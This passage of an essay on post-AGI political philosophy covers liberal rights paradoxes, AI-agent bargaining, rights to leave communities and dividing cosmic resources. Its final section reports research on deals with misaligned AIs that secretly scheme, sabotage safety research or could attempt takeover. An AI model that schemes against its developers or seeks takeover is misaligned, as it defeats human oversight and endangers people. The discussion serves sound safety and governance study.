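3. Lewd reads it. Both of them would rather Prude did.

"Lewd reads" therefore beats "nobody reads", which beats "Prude reads", which beats "Lewd reads". Each option loses to another, so society cannot choose any of them.

The problem in this story could also arise between people who aren't busybodies. AGI may let people alter their own minds, and then even people who love each other could have good reason to care about each other's private choices. Suppose Dev and Elsa are married, and each can have an enhancement that greatly improves memory but slightly changes personality. Each would accept the change in themselves but loves the other as they are. To each of them, being enhanced is worth 2 and having an enhanced spouse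 is worth −3.

| | Dev | Elsa |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is enhanced | 0 | 0 |
| Only Dev is enhanced | 2 | −3 |
| Only Elsa is enhanced | −3 | 2 |
| Both are enhanced | −1 | −1 |

Whatever Elsa does, Dev is better off by 2 if he has the enhancement, and Elsa gains the same from having it, whatever Dev does. If each has authority over their own brain, society cannot choose any outcome in which either of them is unenhanced. That leaves only the outcome in which both are enhanced, though both would prefer that neither were enhanced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two countries that drop their protections for digital workers are in one too.

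The conflict disappears if nobody's welfare depends on other people's private choices, but Parikh points out that this often fails. Even someone's sleeping position matters to a spouse who hears the snoring. No cycle could arise under the weaker condition that everyone puts their own private matters first and cares about other people's only when their own are unaffected. Dougherty and Edward (2022), in *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox*, prove a result of this kind. Dev and Elsa don't meet the condition, because each cares more about the other's enhancement than about their own.

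The three conditions contradict each other only because the rule must work for every possible set of preferences. How often freedom and unanimity conflict in practice depends on how much people mind what others do with their own lives.

### When two people's rights clash

Allan Gibbard found that individual rights can conflict with each other even without the Pareto principle. Suppose Finn and Grace can change their faces at will and have the same two to choose from. Finn wants to look like Grace, and Grace wants to look different from Finn. Grace would prefer to change her face whenever the two match, and Finn would prefer to change his whenever they differ. Each has authority over their own face, so every combination violates somebody's right as Sen defined it.

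Suzumura, who credits the general result to Farrell and Gibbard, calls a set of rights coherent if it contains no loop of this kind. A set of rights is free of conflict under all possible preferences if and only if it is coherent. Giving two people full control over one feature each is enough to create a loop.

Gibbard's first remedy was to protect a preference only if it is unconditional. The face Finn wants depends on what Grace does, and the face she wants depends on what he does, so neither preference would be protected. The remedy doesn't help Dev and Elsa, who both want the enhancement unconditionally, so their rights still conflict with what they both prefer.

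### Permissions, contracts and meddling

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought Sen had misdescribed rights. In his view, people exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. The rights themselves do not rank outcomes for society. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) develop a similar idea using game forms. A game form lists the actions each person may take and the outcome of every combination, without mentioning anyone's preferences. They argue that Sen's definition often conflicts with our ordinary idea of a right. For instance, if Finn wrongly guesses which face Grace will choose, he ends up with an outcome he would like to change, but nobody has violated his right to choose his own face.

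This describes most rights better than Sen's version does, and it removes the contradiction, because permissions to act cannot form a cycle. But Dev and Elsa still each do something they have a right to do, and both end up at −1 when they could have had 0. Changing the definition of freedom may not help either. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account, people are unfree if someone has arbitrary power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004) that this account is formally very similar to Sen's and runs into a version of the same paradox.

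Perhaps people should be able to give up their rights by agreement. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* describes a system of Gibbard's in which people can waive their rights. Dev and Elsa could promise each other to stay as they are. However, each would gain 2 by breaking the promise if the other kept it. A penalty of more than 2 would deter this, but someone would have to examine their brains to know whether to impose it. Enforcing an agreement that Prude will read would likewise require someone to watch Prude do it. If people live for centuries, a promise made at thirty could bind someone whose values have since changed greatly, so a society that cares about freedom would probably want such waivers to expire.

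Sen preferred to limit the Pareto principle. His proposal, as Suzumura reconstructs it, separates what people prefer from what they want society to count. A liberal, in this special sense, wants society to count only those of their preferences that are compatible with others' preferences about their own protected spheres. Society still counts all of a liberal's preferences about the liberal's own sphere, so liberals need not sacrifice themselves for their principles. If rights are coherent, a single liberal is enough to avoid the paradox. If Prude is a liberal, she still dislikes the thought of Lewd reading the book, but she does not want society to count that preference. There is then no unanimous preference to respect, so Lewd gets the book.

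This works well when someone volunteers. If nobody does, the state would have to decide which preferences to ignore, which would not be easy. Elsa's wish that Dev stay the man she married concerns his private life, but it is also one of the things she cares about most. And calling an objection meddlesome assumes that the choice affects nobody else. If Chloe creates digital minds that suffer, Ada is objecting on their behalf.

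There are other reasons not to always defer to unanimity. Two cities might both prefer war to a treaty only because each is sure it would win, and at least one of them must be wrong. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies a planner who respects every unanimous preference in a model where people hold different beliefs. The planner has to give some people no weight at all unless there is one forecast that everyone finds most plausible, so even slight disagreement about the best forecast is enough to cause the problem.

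The most defensible position is to treat rights as permissions, let people waive some of them for limited periods, and accept that free people will sometimes end up with results that none of them wanted. Freedom then takes priority where it conflicts with what everyone prefers. Little is lost by this if people's preferences are mostly about their own lives.

### Bargaining by AI agents

Better bargaining could reduce the cost further. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, proposes in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that everyone should have an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates with millions of other agents for them. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. According to the Coase theorem, if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will trade until no further deal could benefit everyone involved. In the simplest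 version, they also reach the same decision regardless of who first held the right.

Suppose the numbers are in thousands of dollars, and consider Dev's enhancement alone, which is worth $2,000 to him and costs Elsa $3,000. If the choice is Dev's, Elsa can pay him $2,500 not to go ahead, and both gain. If he needs her consent, he would have to offer her at least $3,000, which is more than the enhancement is worth to him, so he doesn't. Dev stays as he is in both cases. Payments can also settle the dispute between Finn and Grace, since whoever cares more can pay the other to cooperate.

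Bargaining lets people turn a shared preference into a contract they all sign, without overruling anyone's rights. It rarely happens on a large scale because people must find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier expects agents to make all this very easy. In one of his examples, a parent's agent sets a higher price for driving down the family's street because the child has asthma. A delivery truck's agent receives only the price, and either pays the residents or takes another route. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect agents to make bargaining dramatically easier, though the results will depend partly on whether agents work across platforms or only within one. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency ARIA, describes a future in which agents easily negotiate and check agreements for people. Practical tests are more modest.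 Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment in which an agent would introduce people at a gathering, propose dinners and help negotiate community decisions.

Making negotiation easier does not make people honest about the lowest price they would accept. Suppose a developer needs the consent of three homeowners, whose true minimums are 40, 50 and 60, and would pay each up to 100. Krier suggests that owners enter their minimums privately and that software combine them into one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He argues that exaggerating would not raise an owner's payment and might prevent the deal. But a common price everyone accepts must be at least the highest minimum. If the software sets it there, the third owner gets 60 by being honest and 90 by claiming 90. Krier also proposes a regular tax on whatever value people claim, which makes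 bluffing expensive. That may be reasonable for a house, but someone who would not be uploaded at any price would owe an enormous tax for keeping their own body, so some rights have to stay outside the system.

Somebody must also decide who starts with which rights. In the example of Dev's enhancement, the decision was the same under both rules, but Elsa was 2.5 poorer when the choice was Dev's. Giving Dev the choice also gives him a reason to pretend he wants an enhancement, so that Elsa will pay him not to have it. Krier accepts that the starting position is a "constitutional choice". He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries, and change them through democratic politics. He also admits that the starting point can affect which deal people reach, since a poor farmer who needs cash may sell the right to clean air cheaply, and people often demand more to give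 up a right than they would pay to get it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that an efficient bargain need not be fair.

The other gap is enforcement. In one of Parikh's examples, Sona offers Ravi a car for $600. It cost her $500 and is worth $900 to him, so she gains $100 and he gains $300. If Ravi gets a gun, he can demand the car without paying, so that he gains $900 and she loses $500. He will choose to buy it only if the law makes the threat worth less than $300 to him. Faster negotiation would not help Sona. Krier therefore keeps the state to guarantee contracts and basic rights, but a government strong enough to enforce everyone else's agreements can break its own. He hopes public records and automated audits would make this harder. They would expose a broken promise, but someone would still need the power to act on it.

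### Markets with AI delegates

All this assumes that agents faithfully represent the people they serve. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks what happens to a classic result, the first welfare theorem, when they may not. The original theorem gives conditions under which a competitive market is efficient, meaning that no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Perrier adds rights, public institutions and AI delegates to the model, and proves that the market is still efficient if seven conditions hold:

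1. Society has settled, before trading starts, whose welfare counts.
2. Every right that affects welfare has a price, or else society assigns or protects it. Comparisons between outcomes leave the assigned and protected rights unchanged.
3. Each AI delegate pursues its client's welfare, or faces a charge that leads it to choose as if it did.
4. Nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs, preferences or autonomy without paying compensation or coming under some form of regulation.
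5. Buyers can verify what they are getting and who is liable for it, and prices reflect this.
6. Nobody is powerful enough to influence prices, and everyone whose welfare counts gets the best they can afford.
7. Welfare changes smoothly, and some small change in the goods and rights people can buy would always make them a little better off.

The proof resembles the original one. Suppose some alternative were better for one person and worse for nobody. That person must be unable to afford their share of it at current prices, or they would already have chosen it. Everyone else's share must cost at least as much as what they have now. The alternative would therefore cost more in total than the current allocation, but in equilibrium no feasible alternative does.

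If a condition fails, the market might still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Perrier also gives a limit on the damage from unfaithful delegates. If a delegate's score for each option is always within 5 points of its client's true welfare, the client loses at most 10 points, because the delegate may overrate a bad option by 5 and underrate the best one by 5. There is no such limit for manipulation. A company could sell a cheap and popular service while using it to change what its customers want, and its prices would not reveal the harm.

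The theorem does not resolve the conflict between Dev and Elsa. In Perrier's model, a person's welfare depends on their own goods and rights and on public institutions, but never directly on what someone else does in private. Elsa's feelings about Dev's brain would count as an outside effect that someone must first price or regulate, and to do that, society has to decide whether Dev needs her consent.

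## Self-governing communities and the right to leave

People disagree about whether Dev should need Elsa's consent, so any single rule would bind some people who reject it. A popular response is to let communities make their own rules and let anyone who dislikes those rules move elsewhere. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) reviews writing on AI alignment, effective altruism and related subjects, and finds that this idea is arguably the closest thing to a consensus on what a good society after AGI would look like.

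### Three versions of the proposal

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) presents a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, including its inhabitants, and each of them can leave for a world of their own invention. Nozick calls a world an "association" if everyone may leave and an "east-berlin" if some may not. An association is stable if no member can think of another stable association they would rather join. You could not be a tyrant in a stable association, because your subjects would all prefer the same world without you and would leave for it.

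The nearest real equivalent is a wide range of communities that people can reshape, leave, and join if the members accept them. Nozick did not believe that one kind of society could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra. Even if one were, he thought people would have to try many kinds to find it. Communities within this libertarian framework need not be libertarian themselves. A commune can require all its members to share equally, and a religious town can restrict which books circulate.

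In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues from freedom of conscience that people should be free to live with others who share their convictions, and to leave a group whose authority they no longer accept. He pictures a good society as an archipelago of communities in a sea of mutual toleration, with many overlapping authorities.

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander worries about indirect harms. A tobacco billboard injures nobody directly, but it may lead more people to smoke. If the state may ban anything that does indirect harm, every group will try to ban what it dislikes. Alexander therefore imagines a wizard who reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. One island can ban billboards while another permits everything, under a common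 government called UniGov.

The three proposals differ mainly in how much the common authority does.

| | Nozick | Kukathas | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of the common authority | Prevent invasions, settle disputes between communities, enforce the right to leave | Keep the peace without judging how communities live | Prevent war, pollution and unwanted media from other communities; enforce the right to leave |
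| Help for people who leave | Whatever their contracts provide | None owed | Free transport, and a capital that admits everyone |
| Children | Must somehow learn about other communities | Left largely to families and communities | Strict laws on child-rearing, and a compulsory class about other communities |

### Where pluralism and freedom conflict

Four claims are each attractive or plausible, but they cannot all be true:

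1. Communities may live by any values they choose.
2. Some communities will choose values that require them to restrict their members.
3. Every person keeps control over certain matters in their own life.
4. No outside authority may override a community.

If communities may live by any values, including restrictive ones, some people will lose control over matters they should decide for themselves. Someone then has to protect them from their own community, but the last claim forbids this.

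A right to leave is supposed to solve this. If a nun is free to leave a strict convent and stays, she has arguably chosen its rules, so she still controls her own life. But this solution requires small exceptions to the first and last claims. A community may not forbid its members to leave, and someone outside must be able to stop it if it tries. The proposal is therefore contradictory unless it allows these exceptions. If it does, its success depends on how well the right to leave protects people.

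The right to leave can help even those who never use it, because leaders who want to keep their members must treat them tolerably. Alexander suggests that factory owners would let their workers unionise once the workers could move to a communally owned factory down the road. But the right protects people less when their alternatives are worse or moving is harder. Suppose life elsewhere would be worth 12 to both a brother and a sister, but the difficulty of moving would reduce that by 2 for him and by 9 for her. He will leave if his life at home is worth less than 10, but she will leave only if hers is worth less than 3. The leaders can therefore treat her much worse than him without losing her, although both have the same right to leave.

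### Okin's objection and Kukathas's reply

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that many women are in the sister's position. Some communities give girls less schooling than boys, marry them off young and raise them to defer to others. By the time a woman wants to leave, she may have children to look after and no way to earn a living. She may also find leaving unthinkable. So the people who most need the right to leave are often the least able to use it, and they have less influence at home because nobody fears losing them. Okin also thought women should not have to give up their families and culture to be treated as equals.

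Kukathas replies that a choice can be free even if making it means losing a great deal. He also doubts that outsiders can be trusted to do better. An authority strong enough to reform communities will sometimes be wrong, and it can impose its mistakes on all of them. For much of the twentieth century, Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families, supposedly for the children's own good. Kukathas accepts that under his proposal, some communities would leave children unschooled or deny them conventional medical care.

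His point about cost doesn't help the sister, though it may be right about the meaning of "free". His point about fallible authorities is stronger, but it counts mainly against officials with broad powers to judge a culture. Helping an adult who asks to leave requires much less judgement than deciding whether her upbringing was acceptable.

Children need more than that, because they never chose to join and may be too young to know that they can leave. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Most Amish children later join the church, perhaps because they like the life, or perhaps because they have few alternatives after eight years of school. Bader similarly argues in *The framework for utopia* that if leaving a community is hard, staying is not enough to show that people think it is the best one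 for them.

Alexander would have a UniGov representative teach every child about the other communities and how to reach the nearest official who can arrange a move. This would be a small burden for most communities but a serious one for any whose way of life depends on ignorance of the alternatives. Nozick's example is a community that does not want its children to know about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. More protection for children therefore means fewer ways of life can survive. A reasonable compromise is to let adults accept severe restrictions for themselves but require communities to raise children who can leave when they grow up.

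### What makes leaving possible

People who leave need somewhere to go. Ramsahoye points out that existing states own the vast majority of land, which leaves no new territory for people who want to start a different kind of society. The right to leave is also worthless if every existing community refuses newcomers, which is why Alexander's capital has to admit everyone. Space would provide more room, but *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that a journey between stars could take so long that the destination would be unfamiliar on arrival.

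People who want to leave also need resources. In 1970, the Supreme Court of Canada denied a share of a Hutterite colony's property to men who had helped build it up and had been expelled for joining another church. Under such a rule, someone can work for decades and leave with nothing. But communities can have fair claims too. Nozick mentions a person whose community paid for their education on the explicit agreement that they would use their skills there. Alexander considers higher taxes for people who benefit from a community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

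Contracts can remove the right to leave. Nozick thought a free system would even let a person sell himself into slavery. Bader observes that this is hard to reconcile with the thought experiment, which requires that people be able to move whenever their preferences change, whatever they have signed. Otherwise, a community could become an east-berlin by asking each new adult for a lifetime promise to stay. Making such promises expire, like other waivers of rights, would prevent this, but people who want to bind themselves for good would be unable to do so.

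Ramsahoye describes states that use AI to screen every message from outside. The same filters could protect a community from manipulative propaganda, so a ban on filtering might destroy the cultures that the archipelago is supposed to preserve. Alexander lets each community decide how much contact it wants with the others, so his compulsory class is an exception to that rule.

Even with all this, people may not move. Americans can choose among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet Alexander saw little politically motivated movement between them. He attributed this to property, friends, family and jobs. AGI might make jobs and property less of an obstacle by making everyone rich, but leaving would still mean living apart from friends and family.

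### The authority that nobody can leave

The right to leave holds against every community only if some body can overrule any of them. UniGov, for example, will burn the city of any community that tries to stop someone from reaching its embassy. No community can be free to leave the enforcer's authority, because one that wanted to trap its members could simply withdraw first. Liberal states already play this role, though huge differences in capability would make it harder after AGI. The enforcer might also use its strength to seize power, which is a separate problem. Even an enforcer that never abused its position would impose some values on everyone. If a community believes that anyone who abandons the faith is damned, it will see a free ticket out as an attack on its children's souls.

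Bader's reply on Nozick's behalf depends on separating two kinds of preference. People's preferences about how everyone else should live cannot all be satisfied, since one group may want the whole world to convert and another may want it to give up religion. Their preferences about the community they belong to could in principle all be satisfied at once. Bader argues that the minimal state is the most extensive state that is always compatible with satisfying all of these. Would-be conquerors could still live by their principles among themselves but could not force anyone else to. Nozick later defended a similar minimum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he held that a society may compel people only to respect a set of negative rights, which are rights against interference.

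This reply succeeds against the charge that the framework is just one more utopia. A rule that people may leave does not settle how they should worship, work or love, so many ways of life can exist under it. But the framework is not neutral. Bader accepts that any framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different one. Making the right to leave more real also makes the framework less thin, because it adds a compulsory class, limits on contracts, a place that admits everyone, and taxes to pay for them. Each addition protects some members but takes something away from communities that object to it, so how far to go is a trade-off.

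### Minds designed never to want to leave

Nozick's thought experiment raised a version of this problem. You could imagine people who want above all to live in your world, even as "abject slaves", and who would never leave because no other world could seem better to them. He therefore ruled out designing the inhabitants or their world in a way that you know will make them want to stay. He also noted that in the real world, we cannot create all the people we would like to exist. A community that could manufacture digital minds would come much closer to doing so.

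Even the sister would leave if her life became bad enough, but a mind of this kind would stay regardless, so the right to leave would give it no protection. Brainwashing has the same effect on existing members. Bader points out that a community of brainwashed people can count as a utopia by Nozick's standard, because the standard depends on whether the community suits its members' preferences, regardless of where those preferences came from.

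To prevent this, the common authority would have to regulate what kinds of minds people may create. A ban on shaping a new mind's preferences would be too broad, since most parents try to raise children who will like their home. A narrower rule would require every mind to be able to want to leave if its life went badly. It would permit contented minds as long as mistreatment could make them want to leave. People who think it is wrong to create willing servants, even well-treated ones, would want a stricter rule.

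It would also be difficult to check whether a mind would ask to leave if it were mistreated. Inspectors could test this by mistreating a copy, but the copy might matter morally too. To avoid harming anyone, they would have to understand the mind well enough to predict its response.

### Minds that suffer

Suppose Chloe's community runs simulations of historical wars for entertainment, and the simulated soldiers feel pain. They do not know that any other place exists. Even if they did, someone else would have to move them, because they run on the community's computers. The common authority could tell them about the alternatives and offer to transfer them, but this would help only minds that can understand the offer. Some digital minds, like many animals, might be able to suffer but unable to understand such an offer. Nozick gave the right to leave to "rational" beings, meaning those with whatever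 properties give humans their full rights, and he left open what those properties are.

Minds that cannot ask to leave need a direct ban on cruelty that applies inside every community. Bader's argument sets aside preferences about how other people live, but it doesn't rule out this ban, which would protect the soldiers, who, like children, never agreed to join. Chloe might reply that the soldiers are only characters in a game and feel nothing. The authority would have to decide whether she is right and impose its answer on communities that disagree about which minds can suffer. It would also have to inspect the computers of communities that want to be left alone.

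## Dividing resources among rival values

Even communities that leave each other alone compete for territory, energy and raw materials. AGI could make all of these far more plentiful, especially by opening up space, and optimists hope that a large enough stock would give the followers of every system of values nearly everything they want. Whether this is true depends on how much people value each extra unit of resources.

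Value is diminishing if each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before. For example, a second house usually improves someone's life less than the first did. Value is linear if every unit adds the same amount. Someone who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible has roughly linear values, because the billionth star system could support about as many lives as the first.

### Paretotopia

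In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that enormous growth would make greed not worth the risk. He used the name "Paretotopia" for the range of outcomes in which every party gains hugely.

Suppose two countries each own half a unit of resources, and each values every doubling of its wealth equally. If the total grows by 50% and one country takes 90% of it, the other falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and has good reason to fight. If the total grows a thousandfold and one country takes 90%, the other still becomes 200 times richer. Equal shares would make each country 1,000 times richer, which is about 10 doublings. Taking 90% would make the country that takes it 1,800 times richer, or about 10.8 doublings. A country should therefore settle for half if trying to take 90% carries more than about an 8% chance of leaving it with no gain.

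In this model, having 90% instead of half is worth 0.8 of a doubling whether the world is poor or rich, so growth does not make the larger share less tempting. But growth adds a windfall that a failed grab would forfeit, so the parties have to foresee it and agree on the division beforehand. Drexler's later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, accordingly treats the division as a single decision. It also suggests that the model overstates how much the very rich want more, since most people would care more about going from $100,000 to $200,000 a year than from $100 million to $200 million. It concedes that a desire for power over other people remains a problem.

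### Near and distant resources

Division works even better when people want different things. Suppose Ada, who wants to preserve Earth, cares almost entirely about the nearest 1% of the resources humanity could ever reach, while Chloe, who wants to create digital minds, values every part of those resources equally.

| | Value to Ada | Value to Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1% | 99 | 1 |
| Remaining 99% | 1 | 99 |

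If they split both regions evenly, each gets 50 points. If Ada takes the nearest 1% and Chloe takes the rest, each gets 99 points out of 100. The extra 49 points each are their gains from trade, the amount by which an exchange leaves people better off. Nash bargaining, a standard rule for fair bargains, picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which here is the second division.

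*Stratified Utopia* uses this coincidence to divide up the whole cosmos. Earth would stay recognisable, with jobs and weekend parties but no factory farming or extreme poverty. Shells further out would hold people who live for centuries, then virtual worlds, then minds very unlike ours, and finally matter arranged to produce as much value as possible by some exotic standard. Firewalls would keep people in the inner shells from learning about the outer ones, so that ordinary life still felt meaningful. These firewalls are hard to reconcile with a right to leave, although people who would approve on reflection would be moved outwards when they die.

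The essay puts the chance of such an outcome at about 5%. It multiplies rough probabilities for four premises: that resources go to whoever values them most (75%), that both kinds of values have comparable influence when the division happens (50%), that they still want different resources by then (45%), and that the division lasts (30%).

### When both sides want everything

Ben wants humans to settle as many star systems as possible, and Chloe wants to fill as many as possible with computers. If both have linear values and no system can serve both purposes, any gain for Ben is an equal loss for Chloe, so they can't both gain from trade. This would still be true if the universe turned out to be ten times larger, though each could then have ten times as much. Drexler's argument against greed also fails, because someone with linear values prefers a 60% chance of everything to a guaranteed half.

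Ben and Chloe could avoid dividing the resources if the same ones satisfied both of them. For example, Chloe's computers might run simulated people whom Ben counts as human. But similar values do not always make a compromise easier. Two sects that each want to fill the galaxy with worship of their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Few people today have linear values on a cosmic scale, meaning that they value each additional galaxy as much as the last. That could change as people get richer, because they will have satisfied their other wants and will spend what remains on whatever they never tire of. This could be a noble cause or simply a desire to own as many galaxies as possible.

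### Convergence and compromise

People wouldn't need to bargain over resources if they came to agree on how to use them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse doubt that such agreement will happen. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would be "mostly great", which Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines as at least half as good as the best future humanity could feasibly achieve.

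People with different values agree today that health and wealth are good because these are useful for almost any purpose. Better technology would let people pursue their ultimate aims directly, and these can conflict. Someone who cares only about pleasure might aim for uniform bliss with hardly any desires left, which would look empty to someone who thinks a good life consists of getting what one wants. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their values may move much further apart as they do more.

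Past moral progress gives only weak grounds for hope, because many mistreated groups improved their position by protesting and organising. Chickens cannot do this, and digital minds designed never to complain would not do it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is a dilemma. If moral truths exist independently of what people think, they may be so alien that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If no such truths exist, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to reach the same moral views. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences was best. Superintelligent advisers might not help much, since people could choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do now.

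This is a good case against exact agreement, but it matters less if people would accept a wide range of outcomes. Someone who would be happy with any of a thousand free and prosperous societies needs much less agreement from everyone else.

Wealth alone may not make people generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

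MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. If most people would be content with the Milky Way, a minority with better values could have all the other galaxies. People who care about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well, if good treatment is cheap. But the minority would also have to deal with everyone else whose values are linear. They guess that if 1 in 1,000 people is altruistic, about 1% of people with linear values will be. If wealth were evenly spread, the altruists would start with only 1% of what that group owns, and the owners of the other 99% would have little reason to sell.

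MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it might be. These arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to 5–10%. The estimate is an average over possible futures, not a probability of success. In Forethought's summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he adds the "big caveat" that he is setting aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale.

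Politics could keep trade from starting. If a handful of people hold all the power, perhaps none of them will have the right values. A majority could also ban whatever a minority values most, even if the ban does the majority little good. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such a ban to the laws against psychedelic drugs in most rich countries.

### Objections that distance does not remove

Ada and Chloe's bargain depended on Ada caring little about what happens far away. If she instead believes that digital minds suffer terribly, and loses a point for each 1% of resources that Chloe devotes to them, her score under the same division falls from 99 points to zero.

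A reader of *Stratified Utopia* made a similar objection, that people who see wild nature as a hell of suffering cannot compromise with people who see a world managed by AI as torture. The author replied that the first group usually cares about scale, so they would care much more about distant galaxies than about Earth. That preference may protect Earth, but someone who counts suffering wherever it occurs will find the most to object to in the outer 99%.

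A better reply is that some of these objections can be met with little sacrifice. Suppose Chloe agrees to create only minds that independent inspectors judge to be happy, and this lowers her score by a tenth. She still gets about 89 points, and if the inspectors convince Ada, Ada's score returns to 99. But if Ada thinks that any digital mind is an abomination, she wants none to exist, so she and Chloe can't both get what they want, however large the universe is.

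### Threats

Suppose Ben does not care about digital minds. He could threaten to create a billion suffering ones unless Chloe gives him a galaxy. If she refuses and he goes ahead, the result is terrible by her standards, and if she agrees, she loses the galaxy. Either way, she is worse off than if Ben had never existed, which is not true of an ordinary trade.

Even rare threats could do great damage. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay, considers what happens if people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats. If good and bad things count equally, the total value falls from 100 to 98. If bad things count 100 times as much, it falls to −1, which is worse than an empty universe. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

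One defence against threats is never to give in. If everyone knows that Chloe will refuse, they gain nothing by threatening her. However, she has to convince them that she will, and Ben may bind himself to carry out his threat before she has convinced him. The technology that makes contracts reliable would also make threats more believable.

The law could also forbid threats. Forethought doubts that anyone can draw the line objectively, since the law punishes threats of violence but lets someone ask for money by saying he will be miserable without it. A ban on cruelty would avoid part of this difficulty by forbidding Ben to create the suffering minds, whatever his motive. But it would not stop him from threatening to do things that only some people consider bad, such as levelling a mountain range that Ada loves on an uninhabited planet.

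### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Under their bargain, Chloe ends up with 99 times as many resources as Ada. If she later takes Ada's share, the nearest 1%, her score rises from 99 to 100. That is a small gain, but someone with linear values will take it if conquest uses fewer resources than it yields. The bargain is therefore an equilibrium only if Ada can defend herself or something else restrains Chloe. Drexler believes that defences could be good enough to protect the weaker party, but this is a prediction about future technology.

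Another hope is that rivals will make agreements early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. If each side gains less from additional resources the more it already has, each should prefer a guaranteed half to a 50% chance of getting everything. Once one side knows that it has won, it no longer has this reason to sign.

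People are also easier to satisfy now. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, most people today could get most of what they want from goods that quickly become less valuable to them as they get more, whereas bargainers who were already very rich might want more galaxies. But the winner would still have to keep its word. To ensure this, the scenario relies on further rounds of growth, AI systems that hold their owners to their promises, and enforcement by third parties. Nobody has yet shown that these would work on a country that could defeat everyone else.

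### Bargains between humans and AI

The same difficulty is worse when the stronger party is an AI with goals of its own. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that present law is likely to trap humans and such AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to permanently disempower or destroy the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and each side would lose future trades by attacking. According to a commentary at LawAI, they think a right to good treatment alone would achieve less because humans cannot credibly promise to respect it, especially as AI becomes more capable.

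Repeated trade works only while humans have something to offer. Humans now decide whether an AI runs, and they own almost everything it might want. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists other possible sources of leverage, including the threat of mutual destruction during the transition and an AI's wish to show other powers that it honours deals with the weak. Most of this leverage shrinks as AI grows stronger. An AI's concern for its reputation might last, but only if there are other powers whose opinion it cares about.

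Distrust reduces how much a large offer is worth to an AI. In an example from *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, humans sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources. There may be only a 50% chance that they keep the promise, and the AI may halve the offer's value again because it cannot be sure that what it sees is real. If the AI values resources linearly, the offer is worth 12.5% of the future to it, slightly more than a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. Humans would therefore be promising half the future to remove a 10% risk of losing all of it.

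Weaker AIs are more promising partners for deals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI that secretly works against its developers but is unlikely to seize power before a newer model replaces it. The successor may have different goals, so the old model has little to gain by waiting. Developers could pay money into a foundation that represents the AI's interests, and in return the AI would reveal its real goals and stop sabotaging safety research. Most of the money would stay invested until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

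In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, so it might also choose a modest income over a small chance of ruling the world. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that as little as 10 cents a day could be enough, and an AI could easily believe a promise to pay so little. However, developers would have to train this attitude to risk successfully even though they had failed to give the AI the goals they intended.

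The opportunity to trade with misaligned AIs may also be brief. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes how a single jump in capability could take a model from being so well controlled that nobody needs a deal to being so powerful that no feasible offer would satisfy it. No company has the authority to promise an AI a share of humanity's future. A rough calculation in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* suggests that promising 10% of a company's equity for payments to AIs would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about one hundredth, or 0.1 percentage points on the author's estimate of that risk.

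A superintelligence that could already take everything would have little need to bargain. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that if people could read such an AI's mind reliably enough to check that it would keep a promise, they could probably have built one that shared their goals in the first place.

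## Personal freedom and protection against catastrophe

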